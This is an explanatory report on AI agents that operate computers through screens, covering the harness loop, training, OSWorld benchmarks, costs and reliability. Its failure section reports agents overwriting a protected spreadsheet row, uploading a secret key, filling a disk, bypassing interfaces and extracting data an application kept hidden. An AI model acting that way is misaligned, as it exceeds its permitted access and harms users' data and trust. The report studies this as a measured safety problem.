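# When AI agents will be able to use computers as people do, and how to recognise a sudden breakthrough

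## What is a computer-using agent?

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software through its graphical interface, the windows, buttons and fields that people use. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it reads the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types. Many agents also run code or call other tools. Each agent is built around a large AI model that takes in text and images and produces text, the same kind of model used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers were training small systems to click through web pages by 2017. Commercial versions first appeared in late 2024, and by the end of 2026 several large companies were selling them.

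### How the loop works

Take an expense claim. An employee comes back from a trip with three receipts in a folder and a company web form to fill in, and she asks an agent to file the claim. The model cannot touch her computer, because all it produces is text. A separate program, the harness, therefore sits between the model and the machine. It shows the model the screen, carries out the actions and manages the model's memory. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers from the company that makes ChatGPT, likens the harness to the hands on the keyboard and mouse. The work goes round in a loop:

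1. The harness sends the model the employee's request and a list of the actions available. The model often begins by asking for a screenshot.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends the image.
3. The model works out the next step and returns an action, say a left click 640 pixels across and 60 down, where the "New claim" button is.
4. The harness performs the click and sends a new screenshot, which now shows an empty form.
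5. The model asks for the next click or keystroke, and the cycle repeats until it returns a plain message with no action in it.

Computer-using agents work with a small set of actions. *Computer use tool*, the current developer documentation from Claude's maker, Anthropic, lists 17. Most are things a person does by hand, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling and pressing keys. The rest include waiting for a program to load and zooming in on small text. The model can issue several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which saves time. If one fails, the harness has to abandon the rest. Typed text goes wherever the cursor is, so after a failed click the hotel bill could end up in the date field.

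This simple cycle can go wrong in many ways. The model gives positions in the pixels of the screenshot, so if the harness shrinks the image and doesn't scale the positions back up, every click misses in the same direction. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and judge the result after every step. The model receives nothing between screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares this to a flipbook and notes that the model can miss a short-lived notification. Taking screenshots more often helps, but each one adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units in which developers pay for a model's input), and a long task requires many screenshots.

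The user or a cap on the number of rounds can stop the loop before the model decides that it has finished. The cap keeps a stuck agent from running up charges. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do all the safe work first and then ask the user for confirmation immediately before any risky step, which includes submitting anything to a third party. Under that policy, the agent would fill in the whole claim and pause before clicking "Submit".

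The harness can send the model a web page's text and a list of its controls instead of a screenshot. It gets these from the page's internal structure, which a program can read. In a sample program from OpenAI, the model receives a visitor-badge form as some text and two entries, a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model then names the control it wants, so it doesn't have to work out where to click. *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that people in the industry found this approach good enough for most tasks, in many cases more accurate than working from pixels and much faster. This is weak evidence, because it is a secondhand account from a venture capital firm, though the mechanism makes it plausible. The approach works only if the software exposes its structure, whereas a screenshot works for anything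 that appears on a display.

### The screen, the API and the command line

The agent could also submit the claim without filling in a form. If the expense system has an API, which lets one program give commands to another, the agent can send a single structured message with the date, the amount and the receipt attached. On the command line, where typed instructions replace windows and menus, it can rename all three receipts at once. Both methods are usually quicker than using the screen, and neither requires the agent to find a button.

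However, an agent can use an API only if somebody has built one and the agent has permission to use it. Anthropic's *Operate any computer app from your phone with Dispatch* gives typical exceptions: a desktop accounting program, an installed inventory system, and a reporting tool that runs on one machine. Such programs may have no web version and no connector, Anthropic's word for a ready-made link between Claude and another service. These cases are common in older business software. Zhou and colleagues name SAP, Oracle and the hospital-records system Epic as systems where missing or restricted APIs had kept a person in the process. An agent that works through the screen avoids the problem, because every program made for people has a screen interface.

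Access is only part of the difficulty. In August 2025, Zhou and colleagues also doubted that an agent with only general training could navigate a heavily customised SAP installation without extra guidance. They pointed out that new employees need training to use it too.

Most current products mix the routes. Claude tries a connector first and falls back on the mouse and keyboard, which is slower, according to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026). OpenAI goes further in combining the routes, recommending that developers let its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that operate the interface. A script can contain a loop, so an agent with forty receipts to enter could write the steps once and run them forty times. The clicks still happen on the screen, but the model doesn't have to choose each one.

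The choice of route can affect results a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports a test on SpreadsheetBench, a set of realistic spreadsheet-editing tasks. The agent scored 35.3% overall, and 45.5% when it could edit the spreadsheet file directly. People scored 71.3%. The agent's higher score is the relevant one for someone who wants the spreadsheet fixed, but it is a less reliable guide to whether an agent could run a twenty-year-old inventory program with no API, because the agent would not have direct access to the file.

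### How developers train them

After the general training that teaches a model to handle language and images, training a computer-using agent broadly has two stages. In the first, called behavioural cloning, people carry out tasks while software records the screen and their inputs, and the model learns to predict what the person did next. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Demonstrations come first because a model that starts by clicking at random would almost never complete a task such as filing an expense claim, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

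Both stages appear in early work. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions that a website could answer and to show how to find the answers with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers stored the web traffic so that an agent could practise on a fixed copy of the site. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning on MiniWob++, a suite of small browser tasks scored by a program. Earlier systems on that suite could act directly on page elements, even hidden ones. The 2022 agents had only a mouse and keyboard, partly so that recordings of people would translate directly into actions for the agent.

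Companies describe how they train these models only in general terms. Anthropic trained its first computer-using model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and found that teaching it to count pixels accurately was critical. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the model generalised to other software. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that combines the image understanding of GPT-4o, an earlier system, with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning.

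Reinforcement learning is easiest where success is easy to check. A program can check a database to confirm that the claim exists, that the total is right and that three receipts are attached, but it can less easily judge whether the note to the manager was tactful. Researchers now study how to produce reliable scores in quantity as a subject in its own right. *SeekJudge* (2026) proposes a reward framework for these agents and cites related projects such as CUA-Gym, which supplies training tasks that a program can verify.

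### The terms used to measure them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. OSWorld, which comes up most often below, tests whether an agent can control a full operating system such as Ubuntu or Windows. The human baseline is the score that people reach on the same tasks, and it is usually below 100%. On OSWorld it is 72.4%, so an agent that "matches humans" there still fails more than a quarter of the tasks.

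Binary completion is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check. A partial score is the average share of checks passed per task. The two can differ widely. Suppose an agent files ten expense claims, each with five checks, and fails one check on every claim. Its partial score is 80%, but its binary completion is zero.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and generally does better on shorter ones. The agent itself may take ten minutes or all day on such a task. Most people would expect a much higher success rate than half for work such as filing their expenses.

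### A short history

What follows is history, and the early scores say little about what agents can do now.

The World of Bits agents of 2017 completed a range of web tasks using a keyboard and mouse. *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023), a survey of software that works the way a user does, notes that the agents performed poorly compared with people and that the tasks were simple, low-level operations.

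On 22 October 2024 Anthropic opened a public beta of computer use with its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, against 7.8% for the next-best system. It scored 22.0% when it could take more steps, so scores depend partly on the step limit. The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. While staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude once accidentally stopped the screen recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone.

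OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser and was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States. Its model scored 38.1% on OSWorld. Its score on web tasks varied widely with the benchmark, from 58.1% on WebArena to 87.0% on WebVoyager, where most tasks are relatively simple. OpenAI also published a few trials of specific tasks, which may be more informative. Operator built a shopping list in a to-do application in all ten attempts, but formatted text in an unfamiliar editor in only four out of ten. It found a theatre for hire in London in three attempts out of ten, and in eight when the request gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters.

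ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, incorporated Operator. It had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line and access to APIs, and chose among them as it worked. OpenAI had noticed that many requests to Operator were better suited to its text-based research tool.

Claude Cowork came out on 12 January 2026 but could not control the mouse and keyboard until 23 March, when Anthropic added that ability as a research preview. At first it worked only on files in a folder that the user chose and on connected services. Anthropic's *Cowork* gives the example of making a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots, which needs no clicking. The programmer Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, had long described Claude Code, the programming tool Cowork is built on, as a general agent, because a person who knows how to use code and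 typed commands can do almost anything on a computer with them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that Cowork could threaten dozens of startups.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the original benchmark. This is close to the 72.4% human baseline on the original benchmark only by coincidence, because it is a partial score on a different set of tasks.

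On 1 October 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub released a public preview that lets its Copilot assistant control desktop applications on macOS and Windows (GitHub, 2026). GitHub said this lets Copilot use, in particular, older software that has no API or command line. Copilot asks for approval before it takes control of an application. The demonstration video shows it working through an expense report.

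## How well do agents use computers in late 2026?

By late 2026 the best agents finish most short computer tasks but fewer than half of long ones. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks made by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. A typical task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld, released in April 2024, and a little over an hour and a half in OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026.

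### The original OSWorld

Each OSWorld task gives the agent a written instruction and a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and has a live internet connection. One instruction asks for a copy of the last two slides of a presentation that is already open. When the agent decides it has finished, a program inspects the machine to check whether the file is correct. Only the final state counts, and each task is a pass or a fail. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the application lacks the feature, and the agent passes those by reporting that it can't do them. OSWorld has 369 tasks, but most evaluators leave out eight that need a Google Drive account, which gives the total of 361 in a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

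Scores kept climbing after the first commercial agents scored 22.0% in late 2024 and 38.1% in early 2025. The AI model-tracking site gentic.news lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in September 2025 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 73.1% in April 2026, just above the human baseline of 72.4%. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced XLANG Lab's second benchmark.

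The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the 72.4% comes from college students who took the 2024 version of the test, while recent models take a corrected one. XLANG Lab released the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and fixed more than 300 faults, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Those faults presumably caused some of the students' failures, so people would probably score higher on the corrected version too.

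Epoch AI's reviewers examined every task and found them realistic but small. The review uses a count by Abhyankar and colleagues, which found that the median task takes six actions. Filling the background of an open image with green, for example, takes six. Only 5% of tasks take more than fifty. One of these, marking a set of multiple-choice English exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

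Many tasks also need little use of the screen. About 15% require only the command line. Epoch AI found that in another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short scripts. One such task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a script can do it in a few lines, and either method passes the check. A model's score can therefore rise because it has become better at writing scripts, even if it handles windows and buttons no better than before.

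Some tasks are also worded ambiguously. One task is to align the first text box on three slides to the right, the centre and the left. One of Epoch's two reviewers thought this fairly clearly meant the text inside the box, and the other thought it could mean the box itself. The reviewers were surprised how often guessing what was wanted was by far the hardest part of a task. That skill is useful in an assistant, but it is different from operating software.

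About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a price calculation is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the agent has to zoom out a little, but the checker would accept a zoom of 10%, which makes the spreadsheet unreadable. The test has also changed over time. The July 2025 release changed most of the instructions, XLANG Lab has since changed another 10%, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites that can change at any time. When a repair makes a broken task solvable, scores rise even if no model has improved. But these problems are too small to explain a rise from 22% to 83.5%, and Epoch AI also concludes that much of the progress reflects real gains in computer use.

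A near-perfect score would show that an agent can do simple, everyday jobs in common open-source programs on Linux. Epoch's reviewers doubt that the choice of Linux matters much, because training on one operating system helps on others. The score would show little about how well an agent can do hours of connected work or work from the screen alone. Unless XLANG Lab had first repaired the faulty tasks, a score very close to 100% would suggest that the model had learned the stored answers, because an agent that does the price calculation correctly fails that task. The tasks are public, and an agent with internet access could in principle download the finished files, though Epoch knew of no case of this.

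### What OSWorld 2.0 tests

One of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guide to find the account codes and upload rules, then use an old reimbursement portal. The evidence is in Gmail receipts, e-tickets and bank charges, which have to agree. Some of the employee's details appear only in a previous report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the claim. The documents don't resolve one inconsistency, so the agent has to ask the user about it before submitting.

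The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the median on the original test. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (single actions, such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 on the original. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or services. To avoid the trouble with live websites, XLANG Lab built and hosts 31 sites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. New messages can reach the agent while it works. When a task requires the agent to ask the user a question, an AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

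The tasks are partly realistic. About 90% came from a small team of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and time spent with the software. Interviews with people in the relevant jobs produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. The tasks may therefore reflect a capable newcomer's idea of a profession more than an expert's working day. However, two other people completed each task from start to finish before it was included, and XLANG Lab removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous. This filter seems stricter than the one used for the original tasks.

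Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. A program checks the final state of the machine against them, and an AI model judges those the program can't, such as whether an email suits its purpose. The checkpoints judged by the AI model make up 11.5% of the total score.

If each task had 27 checks and an agent passed each check 95% of the time, independently, it would finish only about a quarter of its tasks (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). Real agents' results vary much more from task to task. In June the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with its longest thinking setting, had a partial score of 54.8% and finished 20.6% of the tasks. If its passes had been spread randomly across all the checks, it would have finished almost none. On the tasks it left unfinished, it passed about 43% of the checks.

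The measure a chart shows therefore matters. Epoch AI plots binary completion. Steel.dev, whose leaderboard notes who ran each test and how, ranks by partial score because it separates the systems better. Partial scores are good for comparing models that all fail most of the time, but binary completion is a better guide to how often the claim will be right.

### Where the agents failed

Few of the failures come from clicking in the wrong place. Finding the right control in a screenshot is nearly solved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill. When XLANG Lab's researchers read the runs of their June models, they found agents that clicked and coded competently but then lost track of the task.

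In a purchase-order task, a chat message changes a purchasing rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor constraints. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one of the approvals. In the reimbursement task, agents read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted a report that could still have wrong fields or missing documents. They seldom went back over their work, and recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of each model's effort.

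Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished any task longer than 163 minutes.

Task length only partly explains what agents find hard. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents. One booking site has an advertisement that drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent works from a still image, so it clicks where the close button used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* cites results like this as evidence that time horizons, which are measured on software tasks, carry over only partly to general computer use. The evidence is suggestive but a bit rough, because "easy for agents" means an average partial score above 70% across five models, at least one of which was far weaker than the leaders.

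Some agents did damage. One filled its disk by downloading 372 MB of audio for a mixing task when it had only about 398 MB free. Another uploaded a code project with a secret key still in it. In about a third of the tasks, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% they extracted data that the application kept hidden. XLANG Lab counts this as a safety problem because a careful assistant would stop and ask, but it is hard to distinguish from the shortcuts that make agents better at spreadsheets. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, so even a test centred on graphical software doesn't isolate skill at using the screen.

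All of these runs predate the models now on sale. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at taking in new requirements without dropping the original task and at asking a question when the answer would change the outcome, two of the areas where XLANG Lab found weaknesses. OpenAI also tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke unwanted behaviour, and reported rates of 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. OpenAI wrote and ran that test itself, but the fall from 22.0% to 2.4% is large enough that harmful side effects, at least, have probably become rarer.

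### Results since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly over the summer. Many of the results come from the companies that sell the models, and the test conditions differ between results. Others come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark's development. The table gives the main results, with a dash where the source lists no binary figure. Every run with a known step limit allowed 500 steps.

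| Agent | Who ran the test | Settings | Binary completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | June release, highest reasoning setting, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June release, longest thinking, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Maximum effort, several actions per step | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
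| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | Maximum effort, several actions per step | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | Maximum effort, several actions per step | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Average of five runs, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | – | 70.6% | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release, maximum reasoning, Meta's own harness | 32.0% | 66.9% | Steel.dev |
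| Sai | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark | Simular's own agent system | 28.3% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August release, offline tasks only, best of three runs | – | 69.2% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only, best result at any effort level | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |

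The three rows for Claude Opus 5 show how much the setup matters. Two of them come from the same Snorkel AI board and use the same effort and tool settings, but differ by 13 points on binary completion. The board includes no explanation. XLANG Lab changed both the tasks and the grading between its June and August releases, which is the most likely reason for the difference. OpenAI also cites a fourth figure for the model, 70.2%, which it attributes to an XLANG Lab run on the offline tasks.

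With 108 tasks, scores also depend on chance. An agent that finishes 40% of such work on average would score between about 31% and 49% on most sets of 108 tasks. Chance alone could therefore explain the gap between Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and the higher Opus 5 row at 44.3%, and the two also took different tests.

The step limit alone can reverse a ranking. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), from a company that sells its own agent, lists partial scores at three step limits. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scores 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 20.3%. With 500 steps they are nearly level, at 49.5% and 49.1%, because Opus 4.7 gains far more from the extra steps. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Sai ranks above the lower Opus 5 row on partial score but below it on binary completion.

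Despite this noise, agents are clearly improving. The best agents finished about a fifth of the tasks in June and somewhere between 31% and 44% by the autumn. OpenAI compared two of its own models on the same tasks, and the partial score rose from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents also get further on tasks they don't finish. Fable 5.1 passed about 62% of the checks on tasks it didn't complete, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8, although the modified grading may account for some of the difference.

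### The November models and other tests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use, but neither Steel.dev nor Snorkel AI lists an OSWorld 2.0 result for either model. The closest substitute is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks with outcomes that a program can check. It is a less direct test of computer use because agents can use typed commands, code and APIs as well as the screen, and only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software as the main tool, according to *OSWorld 2.0*.

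On version 1.1 of that test, Snorkel AI lists practically equal pass rates for GPT-6.2 Astra (47.5%), Fable 5.2 (46.9%) and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 4 (46.7%). OpenAI, however, claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2, according to figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The article notes that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

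OpenAI's and Snorkel AI's numbers probably measure different things. For the older GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, while Snorkel lists a pass rate of 34.2%. The gap would make sense if OpenAI's figure gives credit for partly finished tasks. Snorkel lists 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't show that the model improved by 13 points in two months, because the test changed version in between. OpenAI claims an improvement of 5.2 points.

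AutomationBench, which OpenAI classes as professional work rather than computer use, shows a steeper rise. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, against 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra more than doubled Sol's score, a gain of 23.3 points, compared with seven points on another test. Gains can differ this much because a test shows a large gain when many of its tasks were slightly too hard for the older model.

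Pass rates are lower still on some tests of finished office work. Snorkel AI lists a best result of 21.2% on WorkplaceAgents, which covers professional deliverables, and 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra achieved the MBABench score in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but scored only 7.9% in ChatGPT. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, can therefore matter as much as a new generation of model. Neither benchmark specifically tests operating software through the screen, and the low MBABench scores may reflect difficulty with finance more than with spreadsheets.

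### Time and cost

Agents are no longer slow on long tasks. In OpenAI's simulation of response times on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. A skilled person takes about 96 minutes to complete the median task in the full benchmark. The comparison isn't exact, because the sets of tasks differ and Astra often stops with some of the work missing. OpenAI also reports that Astra, with a faster harness, completes web tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor.

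Agents get part of their speed from taking more actions between screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 190 rounds per task when it could take only one action at a time, and 103 when it could send several together. It also finished slightly more tasks when it could send several, 20.6% compared with 18.5%.

The June runs of the leading models were expensive. Opus 4.8, with actions batched together, cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $7,800 for one pass through the benchmark. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and $2,750 for the full run. The cost per completed task, which is closer to what a customer would care about, was about $350 for Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. MiniMax M3, a cheap Chinese model, completed only 4.6% of the tasks, but at $2.40 per attempt it cost just $52 per completed task. These figures make cheap models look better than they are, because someone has to find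 out which attempts worked, and only about one in twenty of M3's did.

Giving the same model more steps or more thinking made little difference. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 9.3% at a medium thinking setting, for $14 per task, and 8.3% at the maximum, for $22. That difference is about one task, so it isn't evidence that extra thinking does harm, but it didn't help. At the top of the table, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%, but Opus 4.8 used about 50% more output tokens.

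Newer systems have changed these figures. Simular reports a cost of $15.70 per task for Sai, or about $56 per finished task, with a higher completion rate than any model in XLANG Lab's June runs. Among the large models, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same prices as GPT-6.2 Astra's for Fable 5.2, which generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

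OpenAI says running GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam costs less than a third as much as running GPT-6 Astra, a larger saving than the 20% cut in list prices can explain. Most of the saving must come from the model using fewer tokens and from cheaper cached input, which is text the model has already processed in a session. OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60%, to $0.40 per million tokens, Newsroom America reports. Computer-using agents should benefit more than chatbots, because an agent working through an expense claim sends much of the same history back to the model at every step.

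## When is an agent good enough to rely on?

An agent is broadly usable when ordinary users benefit from giving it varied computer tasks. That depends on how often it finishes the task, how long it takes compared with a person, what it costs, how wide a range of software it can handle, how much supervision it needs, and how much harm it causes, whether through its own errors or by obeying malicious text on a page. All six have to be good enough at once, so an agent becomes broadly usable only when the last of them is. Reasonable people set very different thresholds for each.

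### Reliability over many steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, steps fail independently, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then q^n. Claude Opus 4.7 takes an average of roughly 30 steps per task on the original OSWorld and 318 on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish about 74% of 30-step tasks and about 4% of 318-step tasks. To finish 95% of the longer tasks, it would have to get about 99.98% of its steps right, or make about one mistake in every 6,200 steps.

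The formula fits one real case surprisingly well. Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it took one action at a time, which implies a success rate of 99.4% per step. At that rate it should finish 83% of 30-step tasks, which is close to the 79–83% that *OSWorld 2.0* reports for the leading agents on the original benchmark. The match is probably partly luck, because tasks vary in length and the longer ones are also harder in other ways.

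The assumption does not hold when an agent can recover from its errors. An agent that types the hotel bill into the date field can see the mistake in the next screenshot and fix it, so only the errors it misses count. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, it would finish 73% of 318-step tasks, compared with 4% without repairs. To reach 95%, it would have to catch and repair about 98.4% of them. Better checking can therefore help as much as making fewer errors in the first place, and the June models did very little checking. Some errors can't be undone, though, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

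Errors aren't independent either. An agent that misreads the company's expense rules at the start will get many later entries wrong in the same way. An agent can also keep repeating a method that doesn't work. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents' speed and cost, Gemini 3 Flash Preview on its low reasoning setting repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It averaged 56 steps per task and scored 33.6% on that setting, compared with 32.5 steps and 57.6% on the medium setting.

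Despite these flaws, the simple model is useful for showing how much the threshold matters. If an agent finishes half the tasks of a given length, the model predicts that it finishes 80% of tasks about a third as long, 95% of tasks 1/14 as long and 99% of tasks 1/69 as long. Suppose, for illustration, that the length it can manage doubles every four months. An agent that finishes half of 96-minute tasks today would reach 80% in six or seven months, 95% in fifteen months and 99% in two years. Two people who agree about the pace of progress could therefore give dates two years apart if one sets the threshold at 50% and the other at 99%.

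### When handing over a task saves time

A user doesn't always need an agent that succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose a person could do a task in h minutes, writing the instructions and checking the result takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person does the task whenever the agent fails, delegating takes c + (1 − p)h minutes of their time on average. This saves them time only if c is less than p times h.

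The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, roughly the best result in June, delegating saves time when setup and checking take less than 19 minutes. At 42%, about what Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.1 on its modified version of the test, the limit is 40 minutes. So an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using if its work is quick to check.

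Short tasks leave much less time for instructing the agent and checking its work. *OS-Omni* (2026) quotes a median of 112 seconds for people doing the original OSWorld tasks. Even at p = 0.9, the user has only about 100 seconds to type the request and check the result, so doing the job by hand will often be easier.

The formula underestimates how useful an agent is in some cases. A failed attempt may leave useful work behind, and if that saves a quarter of the effort, the 40-minute limit rises to about 54 minutes. A company that runs the same task thousands of times can also spread the cost of setting it up. Some tasks would otherwise never get done, such as the small refunds and insurance appeals that Yu Su (2025) describes in *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox*. The gain from these is the money recovered, so the time a person would have taken doesn't matter.

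Failures that nobody notices, however, lower the limit on c. If u is the share of failures that slip through the check, and d is the extra minutes lost to each one compared with catching it immediately, the limit becomes ph − (1 − p)ud. Suppose one failure in ten slips through and each of these wastes a working day of 480 minutes. At p = 0.42, the limit drops from 40 minutes to about 12. At p = 0.2, it is below zero, so delegation loses time even if writing the instructions and checking the work take no time at all. At p = 0.95, it drops only from 91 minutes to 89.

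*Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026), an article from the venture capital firm a16z, gives two examples of how this happens. In the first, an agent copying payment terms from a contract reads "net 60" as "net 30". The record looks plausible, and nobody notices the error until a wrong invoice goes out. In the second, an agent files an insurance claim and the portal confirms receipt. Two days later an adjuster phones the office to confirm a policy number. An employee who had filed the claim would settle this in half a minute, but the agent never hears about the call and the claim stalls. A more capable model might avoid the first failure, but preventing the second requires someone to design a process in which the call reaches whoever is responsible.

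### Speed

In 2025 slowness alone made agents impractical for most people. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. It reports that an agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. Between 75% and 94% of the time went on calls to a large model to plan the next step and reflect on the last one, and very little went on clicking and taking screenshots. Each call included the whole history so far, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

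Two graduate students then worked out the steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks, and the researchers compared these with the steps taken by 16 agents. Even the highest-scoring agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The researchers also devised a score that multiplies each success by the ratio of the person's steps to the agent's. This lowered the result for Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5 from 41.4% to 28.2%, or to 17.4% when actions that a person could take from a single view of the screen counted as one step.

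These figures are now out of date. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra on its low setting averaged about 90 seconds per OSWorld task, faster than the 112-second human median, and scored 90.8%. The tests used a representative set of 50 tasks, and the score includes partial credit. Part of the gain in speed comes from sending several actions at once, as *OSWorld-Human* had suggested. When the researchers limited Astra on its highest setting to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6% but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

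A faster connection to the computer didn't help. The researchers cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to under 0.03 seconds, and Astra's average time rose from 90 to 99 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before the software had reacted. After choosing "Save As", for example, Astra received an image without the dialog box and requested another nearly six seconds later.

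On the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Astra scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes per task. OpenAI's own figure of 40 minutes came from a simulation with a different harness, which probably explains most of the difference. Both times are far below 96 minutes.

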